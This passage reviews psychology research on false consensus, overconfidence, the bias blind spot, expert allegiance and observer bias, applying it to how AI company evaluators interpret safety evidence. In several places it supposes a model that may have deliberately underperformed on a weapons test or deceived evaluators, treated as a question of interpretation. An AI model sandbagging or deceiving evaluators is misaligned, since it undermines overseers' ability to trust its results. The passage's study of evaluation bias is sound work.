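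The way researchers ask the question complicates these comparisons. Galesic and colleagues calculated the effect in nine ways from the same survey, depending on whether each camp estimated its own numbers, the other camp's or both. For people who had lacked money for food in the past year, six calculations showed false consensus. The other three, in which these people estimated only how many others were in the same position, showed the reverse. On average, though, Ross and colleagues' format gave very similar results to Krueger and Clement's, so wording is unlikely to explain the dispute over the Bayesian defence.

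### Paying for accuracy and showing people the answers

Participants in most of these studies gained nothing by being accurate. In *The False Consensus Effect Disappears*, the economists Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel (2001) paid people for good estimates. Participants in groups of sixteen made simple choices, such as whether to take their payment now or a month later with 10 percent interest. In half of the rounds, they saw the choices of four others, picked at random, before estimating those of the remaining eleven. In these rounds, people gave their own choice too little weight. In the other rounds, estimates did follow people's own choices, but the researchers could not tell whether people gave those choices more weight than was justified.

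A later paper by the same economists, *Deconstruction and Reconstruction of an Anomaly* (2004), separated the effect of payment from that of visible information. In groups of four, people started with 10 euros and decided whether to enter a lottery for the whole group. Each yes cost every member 2 euros and gave one randomly chosen member 10 euros. Participants then estimated how many of the 12 people in three other groups had said yes, and an exactly correct guess earned 15 euros.

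Some participants saw how many people in their group had said yes. Nine of these groups contained both kinds of choice, after excluding two people who had taken part before. In seven of the nine, the people who had said yes gave lower estimates than those who had said no, the reverse of false consensus. Other participants saw only their own winnings, from which they could have worked out how many others had said yes. For example, someone who said yes and finished with 16 euros must have won one prize and paid for two lotteries, so exactly one other person had said yes. In all ten mixed groups of this kind, the people who had said yes gave higher estimates than those who had said no.

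The reward was the same in both conditions, so payment alone did not remove the effect. Participants who saw only their winnings also spent less time on their estimates, an average of 59 seconds compared with 77, which suggests that few tried to work out the others' choices. Engelmann and Strobel conclude that people neglect information they have to extract, rather than clinging to their own view as such. Krueger and Clement's last experiment doesn't fit this explanation well. Students imagined 20 other people and knew exactly what each had chosen, yet students who had chosen differently themselves still gave different estimates. But because the people were imaginary and no money was at stake, the experiment doesn't clearly settle which account is right.

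At an AI company, the difference could depend on how a team runs its meetings. An evaluator who sees a table of her colleagues' separate readings is like the participants who saw the choices. If she has to infer those readings from a few comments and the silence of everyone else, she is more like the participants who saw only their winnings, and may fall back on her own reading.

### Agreement inside and outside the company

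The Beta formula extends easily to colleagues. If two evaluators have heard the same n colleagues and differ only in their own reading, the justified gap falls to

1/(a + b + n + 1).

Suppose two evaluators start with a uniform prior and learn how the same 20 colleagues read the evidence. If one evaluator sees deception in it and the other doesn't, their estimates of the share of people in the company who see deception should differ by 1/23, or about 4 percentage points. If their estimates differed by 15 points, they would be giving their own readings too much weight.

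The calculation assumes that the 20 colleagues are a fair sample of the people whose opinions the evaluator wants to predict. For the rest of her company they may well be. They are a poor sample of outside researchers if hiring and daily contact have made the staff think alike. Let r stand for how closely two colleagues' readings match, compared with those of two people picked at random from the wider field, so that r is 0 for independent readings and 1 for identical ones. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent opinions that n colleagues are worth:

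n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

With a correlation of r = 0.5 between colleagues, 20 of them count as 1.9 independent people. Hiring more would barely help, because even a thousand would count as no more than two.

Suppose all 20 share the evaluator's reading. If she counts them and herself as 21 independent observations, she will expect 96 percent of outside researchers to agree. If she allows for the correlation, she should expect about 74 percent. The value of r is invented, and putting the reduced sample into the Beta formula is an approximation, but the difference is large enough to matter. In the first case she would see an outside critic as a rare exception who needs explaining, and in the second she would expect about one in four outside researchers to disagree.

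Proto and Sgroi (2011), in *False Consensus in Economic Agents*, offer this neglect of correlation as a possible explanation of their results. They paid 154 students at the University of Warwick for accurate estimates about their fellow students. The students overestimated how common their own characteristics were, even height and weight, which anyone can observe around campus. People who mostly mix with others like themselves can still learn from those acquaintances, but they make an error if they treat each one as independent evidence.

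An evaluator who assumes that other people share her views can be right about her colleagues and wrong about people outside her company. Hoch had people predict the attitudes of different groups. Only 16 percent of those who made predictions about their graduate school peers projected their own attitudes too much, but 63 percent did so when the target was the average married American consumer.

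## Experiments on interpretation, confidence and perceived bias

Other psychologists, several of them working with Ross, measured confidence, which the false consensus experiments did not. They also studied what people think of those who disagree with them.

### Treating one picture as certain

In *The Role of Construal Processes in Overconfident Predictions About the Self and Others*, Griffin, Dunning and Ross (1990) asked people to predict how much time or money they would spend in loosely described situations. Someone predicting the cost of a celebratory dinner, for instance, must imagine the restaurant and the guests. Participants gave a best estimate and a range around it to show how confident they were.

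Some participants then had to assume that the situation was just as they had pictured it. Anyone who had earlier allowed for doubt about that picture should now have given a narrower range, but the ranges hardly changed. People who had to imagine several versions of the situation gave wider ranges. Participants seem to have been treating the first picture that came to mind as certain. Robinson and colleagues cite this work to support their point that people make too little allowance for uncertainty in how they interpret a situation.

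A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If Y is the amount spent and C is the construal, the total variance is the average variance within each construal plus the variance between their averages:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | C)] + Var(E[Y | C]).

Suppose the dinner is equally likely to be at a modest restaurant, where the bill averages $40, or an expensive one, where it averages $100, with a standard deviation of $10 at each. The total variance is 10² + 30² = 1,000, so the overall standard deviation is about $32. Someone who considers only the modest restaurant will use a standard deviation of $10, so her range will be about a third as wide as it should be and centred $30 too low.

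In the hypothetical weapons test, the range of 7 to 65 percent covers only the first term of the formula, because it assumes that the model was trying. Griffin, Dunning and Ross therefore provide the most direct support for the prediction that evaluators will set their confidence without allowing for the chance that they have misread the situation. But the participants in that research were predicting behaviour and had to rely almost entirely on imagination. An evaluator has a transcript, which rules out some interpretations and may suggest others.

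Imagining a situation may also create some of the certainty. According to *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review of experiments, people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true, because they temporarily treat it as true while they check how well it fits the evidence. If participants had already done this to make their estimates, telling them to assume they were right would have added little certainty. If the same thing happens at an AI company, an evaluator who writes an explanation of why the model was confused may become more confident in that explanation as she writes it.

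Narrow ranges do not by themselves show that someone has overlooked other construals. *The samplr package* notes that people also give ranges that are too narrow when they answer general knowledge questions, such as the population of Finland, and when they judge what they see or hear. The format of the question matters too. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* summarises research in which people produced ranges that were far too narrow but were well calibrated when they judged ranges someone else supplied. The 1990 experiments are informative because they compare the effects of different instructions on people who all had to produce a range. For an AI company, the research on formats suggests asking evaluators both for a range of their own and for how likely a given range is to contain the true success rate.

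People also rely on a single imagined course of events when they plan their work. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found that people underestimated how long their own tasks would take but did not underestimate other people's times. (This is Michael Ross, not Lee Ross.) Participants based their predictions on a plan for the task and explained away earlier delays as irrelevant. They had the relevant evidence in their own memories, so having evidence does not guarantee that people will use it.

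### Confidence in predicting a roommate

In five studies, Dunning, Griffin and colleagues (*The overconfidence effect in social prediction*, 1990) tested how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. Participants predicted which of two responses a particular person would choose in various situations and stated the probability that each prediction was right. The researchers compared the predictions with the person's own answers.

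Some participants made predictions about a fellow student they had just met and interviewed, and others about their roommates. Both groups consistently overestimated their accuracy, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. Plous (1993), in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, puts the overconfidence at roughly 10 to 15 percent across more than 10,000 judgments in this and a companion set of experiments. People who felt 80 percent sure on average would then be right 65 to 70 percent of the time.

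An evaluator who knows her colleagues well may guess their opinions more accurately, but the roommate results suggest that she would still trust those guesses too much.

These experiments measured people's confidence in predicting other people, so they support the prediction about technical readings only by analogy. An evaluator who asks what a model was trying to do when it deleted its draft is also inferring something about a mind, or something like one, from limited behaviour. But a roommate can say what he would have chosen, while a model's explanation of its own behaviour may be as hard to interpret as the transcript.

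Part of the overconfidence in such studies can be a statistical artefact. If people's stated confidence contains random error, their most confident predictions will include many where the error was upward. Accuracy in that group will then fall short of confidence even if people are well calibrated overall. *Overconfidence* (1999) criticises common analyses for confusing such unavoidable effects with psychological ones, but still found overconfidence with methods that separate the two. This criticism applies less to an average over all of a person's judgments than to a result for only the most confident ones.

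*The trouble with overconfidence* (2008) reports that people tend to underestimate their performance on easy tasks and overestimate it on hard ones. On hard tasks, they also tend to believe, wrongly, that they are doing worse than others. An evaluator reading a puzzling transcript might therefore think her colleagues would interpret it better and still be too sure of her own reading. The figure of 10 to 15 percent comes from students' predictions about other students, so it isn't a suitable correction for an evaluator's stated confidence.

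### A tune only the tapper can hear

A person who knows how to interpret a signal can also misjudge how much of it reaches someone else. Elizabeth Newton studied this in her 1990 Stanford doctoral dissertation. She gave participants called tappers a list of 25 well-known songs, such as "Happy Birthday to You". Each tapper chose a song and tapped its rhythm on a table for a listener, who had to name it. According to *Tappers and Listeners*, an online summary, the tappers predicted that listeners would succeed half the time, but listeners named only 2.5 percent of the songs. The Pastor's Workshop, which retells the study for preachers, says that 120 songs were tapped, so listeners recognised three.

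Most people know the study through retellings like these, which leave out details such as how Newton obtained the predictions. With only three successes, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 7 percent, but even the top of that range is far below what the tappers expected. A tapper typically hears the melody in her head as she knocks, while the listener hears only the knocks, and she does not notice how much of the song she is supplying herself.

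Newton's result bears on the prediction that evaluators' reports will omit interpretive steps that seem obvious to them. After a week with the transcripts, an evaluator may feel that a score of three out of ten and a sentence about confusion convey everything she learned. Her executives get only what she wrote, just as the listener gets only the taps. But a tapper could not have conveyed the melody even if she had noticed it was missing, whereas someone writing a system card can add a paragraph. The result therefore makes it plausible that writers misjudge what readers need, but it does not show that they leave out things they could easily have included.

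The tappers were also right about the song. They misjudged only what the listeners could hear, so the experiment doesn't cover the case of an evaluator who sees a pattern that isn't in the evidence.

### When people know there are two sides

The participants in these experiments had little reason to think about disagreement. People who take sides in a public controversy know that others see things differently, and they tend to overestimate the difference rather than underestimate it. Robinson and colleagues showed this by asking people on both sides to state their own views and estimate the views of each side.

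Their research on abortion used two questionnaires. In one, 27 pro-choice and 25 pro-life members of campus groups rated their sympathy for women in six stories about the decision to have an abortion. They gave the other to an introductory psychology class, where 66 students described themselves as strongly pro-choice and 22 as strongly pro-life. It covered facts, such as the share of abortions performed by the tenth week of pregnancy, and the likely consequences of restricting access.

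Another study was closer to reading safety evidence because everyone interpreted the same document. The researchers gave 23 liberal, 20 conservative and 16 politically neutral Stanford students a one-page account of the Howard Beach case. In that case, a car hit and killed Michael Griffith, a young Black man, as he fled from a group of white pursuers in New York in 1986. The students rated how far they believed statements about the case, such as that the pursuers had deliberately chased Griffith into traffic. Their answers to 12 of these statements gave a score from 0, the interpretation most hostile to the victim, to 100, the interpretation most hostile to the pursuers. The students also read summaries of the closing statements at the trial and rated how accurate they were.

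| Subject | Actual gap between the sides | Gap assumed by pro-choice or liberal students | Gap assumed by pro-life or conservative students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy for the women in the stories | 2.0 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Share of abortions by week ten | 12.5 | 19.2 | 21.6 |
| Harmful results of restrictions (average agreement) | 19.4 | 45.4 | 30.0 |
| Benign results of restrictions (average agreement) | 36.8 | 32.2 | 26.4 |
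| Interpretation of the Howard Beach case | 8.9 | 36.5 | 36.0 |
| Accuracy of the prosecution's closing statement | 14.7 | 48.1 | 39.9 |
| Accuracy of the defence's closing statement | 28.8 | 48.0 | 49.3 |

In the Howard Beach study, liberals averaged 63.2 and conservatives 54.2, so their interpretations of the account were rather similar. Both sides assumed the difference was about four times as large. All 20 conservatives were less hostile to the victim than liberals, neutrals or conservatives themselves expected the average conservative to be. The exception in the table concerns the possible benefits of restricting abortion, such as wider use of birth control, where the actual gap was slightly but not significantly larger than either side expected.

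These results seem to conflict with the prediction that evaluators' estimates of agreement will follow their own reading. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, reconcile them by suggesting that people expect agreement until they learn otherwise. When they learn that someone disagrees, they conclude that the person is biased and therefore that the person's views must be extreme. Robinson and colleagues similarly suggest that people may not think about differences in construal where no public debate has made opposing camps visible. This explanation is reasonable, but neither paper tested it by following the same people before and after they learned of a disagreement.

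If the explanation is right, evaluators may switch from overestimating agreement to underestimating it once everyone knows that one team worries about deception and another does not. Outsiders can make the same mistake. The neutral students assumed the largest gap in interpretations of the Howard Beach case, 40.8 points. A board member who hears that two teams disagree about a model could imagine a deeper conflict than the teams would find by comparing their answers.

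Participants also often exaggerated how extreme their own side was, and saw themselves as unusually moderate members of it. Robinson and colleagues suggest that people hide their doubts from allies because they fear a cool reception, so each person hears less doubt than the others have. Several evaluators who are privately torn about a transcript could each believe that the rest of the team has made up its mind.

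There is more direct support for the prediction about how evaluators will explain dissent. In the Howard Beach study, students rated from 1 to 7 how much evidence and political ideology had influenced their own judgments and those of the other side. Liberals rated the influence of evidence at 4.7 for themselves and 3.7 for conservatives, while conservatives rated it at 5.2 for themselves and 3.9 for liberals. Both groups thought ideology had influenced the other side more. Liberals rated its influence at 4.2 for themselves and 5.5 for conservatives, and conservatives rated it at 3.7 for themselves and 5.7 for liberals. In the abortion study, pro-choice activists underestimated how much the likely consequences of restrictive laws had influenced their opponents. They rated this influence at 2.3 on the same scale, while their opponents rated it at 3.6.

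The participants were small groups of students, and the researchers could not rule out that some students had described a stereotypical partisan when asked for an average one. Participants may also have understated how extreme their own views were. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary theories of stereotyping could explain part of the exaggeration without naive realism. They add that such theories have more trouble explaining why people also exaggerated their own side's views and gave different reasons for their own opinions than for other people's. *Extremism, Power, and the Imagined Basis of Social Conflict* extends the research to disputes over criminal justice, government budget cuts and the Western literary canon. All of these involve political or cultural loyalties, which may be stronger or weaker than the loyalties inside an AI company.

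In a study described by Nautilus, Ross and his colleagues had participants fill in a questionnaire on political issues such as capital punishment, then redistributed the questionnaires at random. Each participant read a stranger's answers, rated how similar they were to their own, and judged what had influenced them. Participants attributed opinions like their own to rational considerations, such as attention to facts, and differing opinions to sources of error, such as wishful thinking and peer pressure. They knew the strangers only from their answers, so disagreement alone was apparently enough to suggest bias. If the same is true of a developer's staff, they could be as suspicious of an anonymous critical review as of one from a known opponent.

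### Exempting oneself from bias

Pronin and colleagues provide the main evidence for the prediction that evaluators will admit bias in general but not in themselves. They described eight biases to 24 Stanford students in neutral terms, calling each one an "effect" or "tendency". One was the habit of taking credit for success and blaming circumstances for failure. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students' mean rating was 5.31 for their own susceptibility and 6.75 for the average American's.

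Because students at a selective university might have good reason to think they reason better than the average American, the researchers asked 30 students in the following year's class to compare themselves with their classmates. The difference was smaller, with average ratings of 5.05 for themselves and 5.85 for their classmates. When the eight biases were analyzed individually, the difference was statistically significant for only four.

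These students rated themselves slightly more prone than their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take, although the difference was not significant. People notice these failings when they happen or when a deadline passes, but nothing comparable alerts a person who reads ambiguous evidence in a self-serving way.

Pronin and colleagues tried to separate this explanation from the simpler one that people deny whatever is embarrassing. They surveyed 76 travellers at San Francisco's airport about a wider set of biases, which other raters had scored for how noticeable and how undesirable they were. On a 9-point scale, travellers rated themselves about half a point less susceptible than others to the hard-to-notice biases, and no less susceptible to the noticeable ones. But the hard-to-notice biases were mostly the undesirable ones too,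 and sorting them by undesirability produced a similar result. The researchers therefore could not separate the two causes, and concluded that they reinforce each other.

Later researchers have treated the blind spot as well established. In a review, Pronin (2006) calls the tendency broad and pervasive. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) notes that even children often report being less susceptible to bias than others, and examines competing explanations. *Bias blind spot* presents a 14-item questionnaire, scored by subtracting people's ratings of their own susceptibility from their ratings of the average American's. This score measures the blind spot for bias in general, but the prediction about evaluators concerns a verdict someone has just reached. Two further experiments by Pronin and colleagues are closer to that situation.

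In one experiment, 91 students rated themselves against other Stanford students on six traits, such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 placed themselves above average. On the next page they read that 70 to 80 percent of people do this, and were asked how the most accurate measures available would rate them. Even after reading this, only 19 of the 79 said that these measures would rate them lower. Most of the others stood by their ratings, and some thought they had been too modest. But at least 33 of the 79 had rated themselves too highly, since at most 46 of the 91 students could be in the better half of the group.

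The remaining experiment is the closest to an evaluator's work because participants judged a test. Twenty pairs of strangers matched photographs of people to descriptions in what they believed was a test of social intelligence. The experimenters then gave them fake scores, telling one randomly chosen member of each pair that they had scored in the 80th percentile and the other that they had scored in the 30th. Both then rated how valid the test was. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the high scorer rated the test as more valid than the low scorer did. The average ratings in those 15 pairs were 4.53 out of 7 for high scorers and 2.13 for low scorers.

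The participants next read about the tendency to favour tests on which one does well, and judged how much it had affected themselves and their partners. Across the 15 pairs, they rated the score's influence on opinion of the test higher for their partners (4.30) than for themselves (3.57). The difference was smaller and not significant when the question was about a "self-protective" tendency. Most of the effect came from the high scorers, who rated the influence at 5.00 for their low-scoring partners and 3.67 for themselves, while low scorers gave nearly equal ratings to both.

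A team at an AI company whose model has just passed a safety test is somewhat like the high scorers, and may see a critic who calls the test uninformative as a sore loser. The comparison is loose, because the students had only a score and their own impression of the test to go on, while evaluators can check whether a test predicts anything. Because the experiment paired only people with opposite results, it cannot show whether evaluators would be more sceptical of a rival company's clean result than of an identical result of their own.

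## Studies of professionals who interpret the same evidence

Most participants in the experiments on construal and bias were students, and few had any training in the judgments they made. AI evaluators are specialists who work with technical data and are expected to report results honestly. Studies of scientists, forensic experts and doctors give some idea of how much expertise and professional norms protect against bias.

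### One dataset, many analysts

In *Many analysts, one data set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, the same records and asked whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The teams chose their own statistical methods and reported their answers as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means that skin tone makes no difference, and a ratio of 2 means that dark-skinned players have twice the odds of a red card.

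The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams, or 69 percent, found that dark-skinned players were significantly more likely to get red cards, and the other nine did not. The differences were not readily explained by the analysts' expertise, their earlier beliefs, or peer ratings of the quality of their analyses. In a passage quoted in RealKM's *2018’s top 100 journal articles* (2019), the researchers conclude that such variation may be difficult to avoid, "even by experts with honest intentions".

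Some of the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because two teams can have nearly the same estimate even though only one of the results is statistically significant. But the difference between odds ratios of 2.93 and 0.89 is substantial, since the first would mean serious discrimination and the second would mean none.

This is ordinary disagreement about method, since competent analysts can differ over choices such as whether to adjust for a player's position. A team would show naive realism if it thought its own choices were the only sensible ones and expected the other teams to reach the same answer. A team that found an effect agreed with 19 of the other 28 teams, while a team that found none agreed with only eight. A single team's confidence interval leaves out the variation between methods.

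Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, repeated the exercise with 70 teams and brain scans of 108 people making risky decisions. The teams tested nine hypotheses, each about whether activity in one brain region was related to some feature of the task. No two teams analysed the scans in the same way. On one hypothesis, 84 percent of teams reported an effect, and on three others, 94 percent reported none. On the remaining five, between 21 and 37 percent reported an effect.

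Teams sometimes disagreed even when their intermediate maps of brain activity were very similar, so part of the disagreement must have come from later steps in the analysis. Similarly, two evaluators can get the same score but disagree about which threshold to apply.

The project also included prediction markets, in which researchers traded contracts that paid more if more teams reported an effect. The price of a contract therefore showed how many teams the traders expected to report one. The traders overestimated this number, even those with direct knowledge of the data.

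These markets are unusually relevant to AI evaluators because experts' expectations of their colleagues could be compared with what the colleagues concluded. But the overestimate is not evidence of false consensus, because a market price combines the forecasts of people who found an effect and people who did not. A simpler explanation is that journals prefer to publish positive results, so researchers who learn from journals expect too many of them.

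Expecting too many positive results is also different from expecting too much agreement. Suppose traders expect 60 percent of teams to report an effect, and only 30 percent do. Their forecast implies that two teams picked at random will agree 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), but the teams actually agree 58 percent of the time (0.3² + 0.7²). The traders would have slightly underestimated how often their colleagues agreed, even though they were badly wrong about what those colleagues would conclude.

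Ordinary methods for pooling studies assume that each study has its own data, but 70 analyses of one dataset share whatever is peculiar about its 108 participants. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, a 2025 reanalysis, applies methods designed for this situation to brain maps from 55 of the 70 teams. It assumes that every team's method is correct in order to study how much the choice of method matters. That assumption is sensible for defensible statistical choices, but it would not suit a dispute over whether a model failed a task on purpose, because one side is wrong and averaging their answers would hide that.

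### Experts who think one side has hired them

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested what happens when experts believe their employer wants a particular answer, a pressure the soccer and brain-scan analysts did not face. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two tools for assessing sex offenders if they agreed to return a few weeks later and score case files for $100 per file. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 people from 15 states took the training and 108 came back. Each met for 15 minutes with a lawyer, who told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence, and gave a pep talk to match. All of them then scored the same three main files, from real past cases. Only four guessed that the job was a pretence.

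One of the tools, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), requires clinical judgment about an offender's personality and has a maximum score of 40. The other, the Static-99R, is a more standardized measure of the risk of reoffending.

In all three cases, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference in the experiment had a Cohen's d of 0.85. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of that size means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give an offender a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert would about 73 percent of the time.

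The researchers also compared every possible pair of opposing experts, since a court usually hears one from each side. In 29 percent of pairs, the prosecution expert's PCL-R score was more than six points higher. The PCL-R's normal error should produce a gap that large in that direction less than 3 percent of the time.

The contrast between 29 and 3 percent exaggerates the effect of being hired by a side, because experts on the same side also disagreed widely. RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has* (2013) reports that in one case prosecution experts gave scores from about 12 to 35 and defence experts from about 17 to 34. A rough calculation can separate the two influences if we assume that the differences between opposing experts follow a bell curve, with an average of three points and 29 percent of them above six. If the average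 were zero, ordinary disagreement would still put about 13 percent of pairs that far apart in the same direction. On this estimate, working for a side roughly doubled the number of large gaps.

Studies of real cases show similar partiality, but *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that they cannot explain it, because lawyers might choose experts who already agree with them. Murrie and colleagues ruled this out by assigning experts to sides at random, so their experiment is good evidence of loyalty. But it does not isolate loyalty, because the lawyer also gave the experts a point of view, and they might have adjusted their scores after hearing the same talk from someone who was not paying them. Naive realism could explain why the experts failed to notice the influence, but not why their scores moved toward the side that had hired them.

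The Static-99R reduced the problem but did not remove it. Prosecution experts' scores exceeded defence experts' by more than two standard errors in 18 to 20 percent of pairs. Counting how many tasks a model solved is like scoring the Static-99R, the more standardized tool, while deciding whether the model's behaviour showed confusion or deception is more like rating a personality. An AI company therefore has more reason to worry that loyalty will bias its judgments of behaviour, though loyalty may also affect the count.

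Later experiments have produced mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave an ambiguous case of suspected child sexual abuse to 159 people in Germany who knew how psychologists assess a witness's credibility. More than half were students. Each participant received a letter and a summary of a phone call with a request to act for the defence, for the lawyer representing the alleged victim, or for the court. Participants rated the credibility of the allegation from 0 to 100, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups.

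The groups did differ in the evidence they found most convincing. Otzipka and Volbert scored each person's selection from −1 (all of it favoured the defence) to +1 (all of it favoured the alleged victim). On average, participants working for the defence scored 0.19 lower than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer, a difference that was barely statistically significant. If loyalty affects which evidence people emphasize but not their final rating, a company that checks only its evaluators' verdicts will miss the effect.

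Participants working for the defence also found the case easier than those working for the court, by about 13 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The defence's letter had given only reasons to doubt the allegation, while the court's letter had given reasons on both sides. As research on construal would predict, people who start with one interpretation may not notice how much the evidence leaves open. An evaluator whose team lead introduces a transcript as "the one where the model got muddled" could similarly overlook other ways to read it.

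The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which letters from opposing sides did affect people's assessments, and a later one in which the same materials did not. The nature of the evidence may explain some of these differences. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises a study of 100 specialists in witness suggestibility, using a simulated abuse case. The experts' tendency to favour the side that hired them seemed to depend on features of the evidence. Otzipka and Volbert add that this tendency appeared mainly where the evidence was ambiguous.

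Research by Chevalier and colleagues found that experts reported and interpreted Static-99R scores differently depending on which side usually hired them. Experts choose their clients to some extent, so the difference could reflect selection as well as loyalty. The finding is still relevant to AI companies because it concerns the step from a score to a written conclusion.

### Seeing bias in the profession

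After the forensic experiment, Murrie and Boccaccini sent the experts their scores, so that each could see how they compared with the others. When the experts were asked who was most likely to favour the side that hired them, "basically everybody thought it was somebody who was unlike them," Murrie told Pacific Standard. Public-sector experts named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced ones.

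This resembles the bias blind spot that Pronin and colleagues found in students, with the advantage that the researchers had already measured a bias in the group. It still does not show that any particular expert was wrong about her own bias, because no expert scored the files for both sides and the experiment could detect bias only in group averages. *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, from the Association for Psychological Science, notes that some experts' scoring showed no bias.

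Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues (2018), in *Cognitive Bias and Blindness*, surveyed 403 experienced forensic science examiners in 21 countries and found the same attitude. The examiners regarded their own judgments as nearly infallible and had a limited understanding of cognitive bias. Many accepted that bias affected other fields and other examiners, but not their own field or themselves. Some of them may have been right, since matching clean DNA samples leaves less room for interpretation than comparing bite marks, but an examiner could not know she was one of them just because she felt objective.

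More knowledge and seniority do not seem to remove the blind spot. *Biases in ecological research*, a 2021 survey of scientists, found that respondents thought their own studies were much less prone to bias than others in their field. This gap was twice as large among senior scientists as among those early in their careers. Respondents in richer and poorer countries differed considerably in how much they knew about biases, but the gap was similar in both groups. Senior scientists may do more careful work, so their larger gap does not prove that they judge themselves less accurately. But it suggests that an AI company should not expect its most experienced evaluators to be the quickest to doubt themselves.

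In the largest survey of this kind, *Bounded research ethicality*, Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög (2024) asked 33,290 researchers in Sweden about their research ethics, and 11,050 replied. The respondents read eight rules of good research practice, such as telling the truth about one's research and openly accounting for one's methods, and compared themselves with other researchers in their field on a scale from 1 to 7. About 55 percent said they followed good practice as much as their peers, 44 percent said more, and fewer than 1 percent said less.

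Respondents also favoured their own disciplines. Twenty-nine percent said researchers in their field followed good practice more than those in other fields, and about 8 percent said less. On average, they rated their field 0.31 points above the middle of the scale, compared with 0.65 points when they rated themselves against colleagues. Both tendencies were strongest in medicine and the health sciences, although those fields have long experience of blinding and other safeguards against bias.

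Lindkvist and colleagues correctly say that most members of a group cannot be better than its median, but the 44 percent who claimed to be better are not a majority. The stronger evidence that some respondents misjudged themselves is that only 1 percent admitted to being worse. For everyone's answers to be accurate, very few researchers would have to behave so badly that they pulled the average well below nearly everyone else, or the less careful researchers would have to be missing from the survey. The second possibility deserves some weight because two-thirds of those invited did not reply.

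The paper also cites an objection from work by Benoît and Dubra, that even perfectly rational people can appear overconfident in such surveys. Suppose that 60 of 100 researchers are careful and 40 are careless, and that two of the careless ones learn of their mistakes. The other 98 have received no bad news, so each can reasonably put the chance that she is careful at 60/98, or about 61 percent, slightly above the 60 percent for the whole group. All 98 would be justified in feeling a little better than average, although 38 of them would be careless. Lindkvist and colleagues did not ask how strongly people held their views, so the survey can't show how much of the difference came from such reasoning.

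The survey therefore shows researchers' flattering view of themselves and their field more clearly than it shows naive realism. The two can have similar effects on how people treat advice. The paper suggests that researchers who think warnings about poor practice are meant for someone else will pay less attention to them.

### Assessors who know which treatment a patient received

Medical researchers have directly measured how knowing which treatment a patient received affects professionals' judgments. In many clinical trials, someone must judge whether a wound has healed or a patient's condition has improved. A blinded assessor does not know whether the patient received the new treatment, while an unblinded assessor does. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which both kinds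 of assessor judged the same yes-or-no outcome.

For each trial, the review calculated the treatment's odds ratio for failure once from the unblinded assessments and once from the blinded ones, then divided the first by the second. A figure below 1 means the unblinded assessors made the treatment look better. The pooled figure was 0.64 (95 percent confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), so the unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36 percent on average.

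They found fewer failures in both groups of patients, but especially among those who had received the new treatment.

| Patients | Failures found by blinded assessors | Failures found by unblinded assessors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treatment | 649 | 421 | −35% |
| Control group | 686 | 563 | −18% |
| Total | 1,335 | 984 | −26% |

In the typical trial, reclassifying 3 percent of the patients would have removed this bias. Suppose, for example, that 100 patients receive a new treatment and 100 do not, and that blinded assessors find 20 failures in the treated group and 25 in the untreated group. The odds ratio is (20/80)/(25/75), or 0.75. If unblinded assessors judge six of the treated failures to be successes and agree about everyone else, the odds ratio becomes (14/86)/(25/75), or 0.49. The two sets of assessors disagree about only 3 percent of the patients, but the unblinded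 odds ratio is about 35 percent lower, which exaggerates the treatment's benefit.

High agreement between assessors is therefore poor evidence that they are unbiased. In the 12 trials with the necessary data, blinded and unblinded assessors gave the same verdict on a median of 78 percent of patients. Evaluators comparing two AI models could likewise agree about most of the transcripts and still give one model an undeserved advantage by resolving the doubtful cases in its favour.

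Loyalty could explain the medical results, since people who work on a trial often hope the treatment will succeed. Hróbjartsson and colleagues rated how involved the unblinded assessors were in each trial, as a rough measure of how much they might want a good result, and found no significant link with the size of the bias. With so few trials, the review could easily have missed a link. The evidence is stronger that knowing which treatment a patient received changed assessors' judgments, whether through hope or expectation. The results do not show naive realism, because the review did not measure how certain the assessors were or whether they expected others to agree.

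The bias appeared larger where outcomes left more to judgment. The pooled ratio was 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, but the association was not statistically significant. The bias did not always favour the new treatment. In one trial comparing a pill with the established intravenous form of the same drug, the unblinded assessors' results strongly favoured the intravenous form. Ratios in individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, so the average of 36 percent is no use as a standard correction for a medical trial, let alone for a safety test.

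*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a 2016 review, reports that unblinded assessors also exaggerated benefits for two other kinds of outcome, ratings on subjective scales and the time until an event occurred. On the scales, they exaggerated benefits by 0.23 standard deviations.

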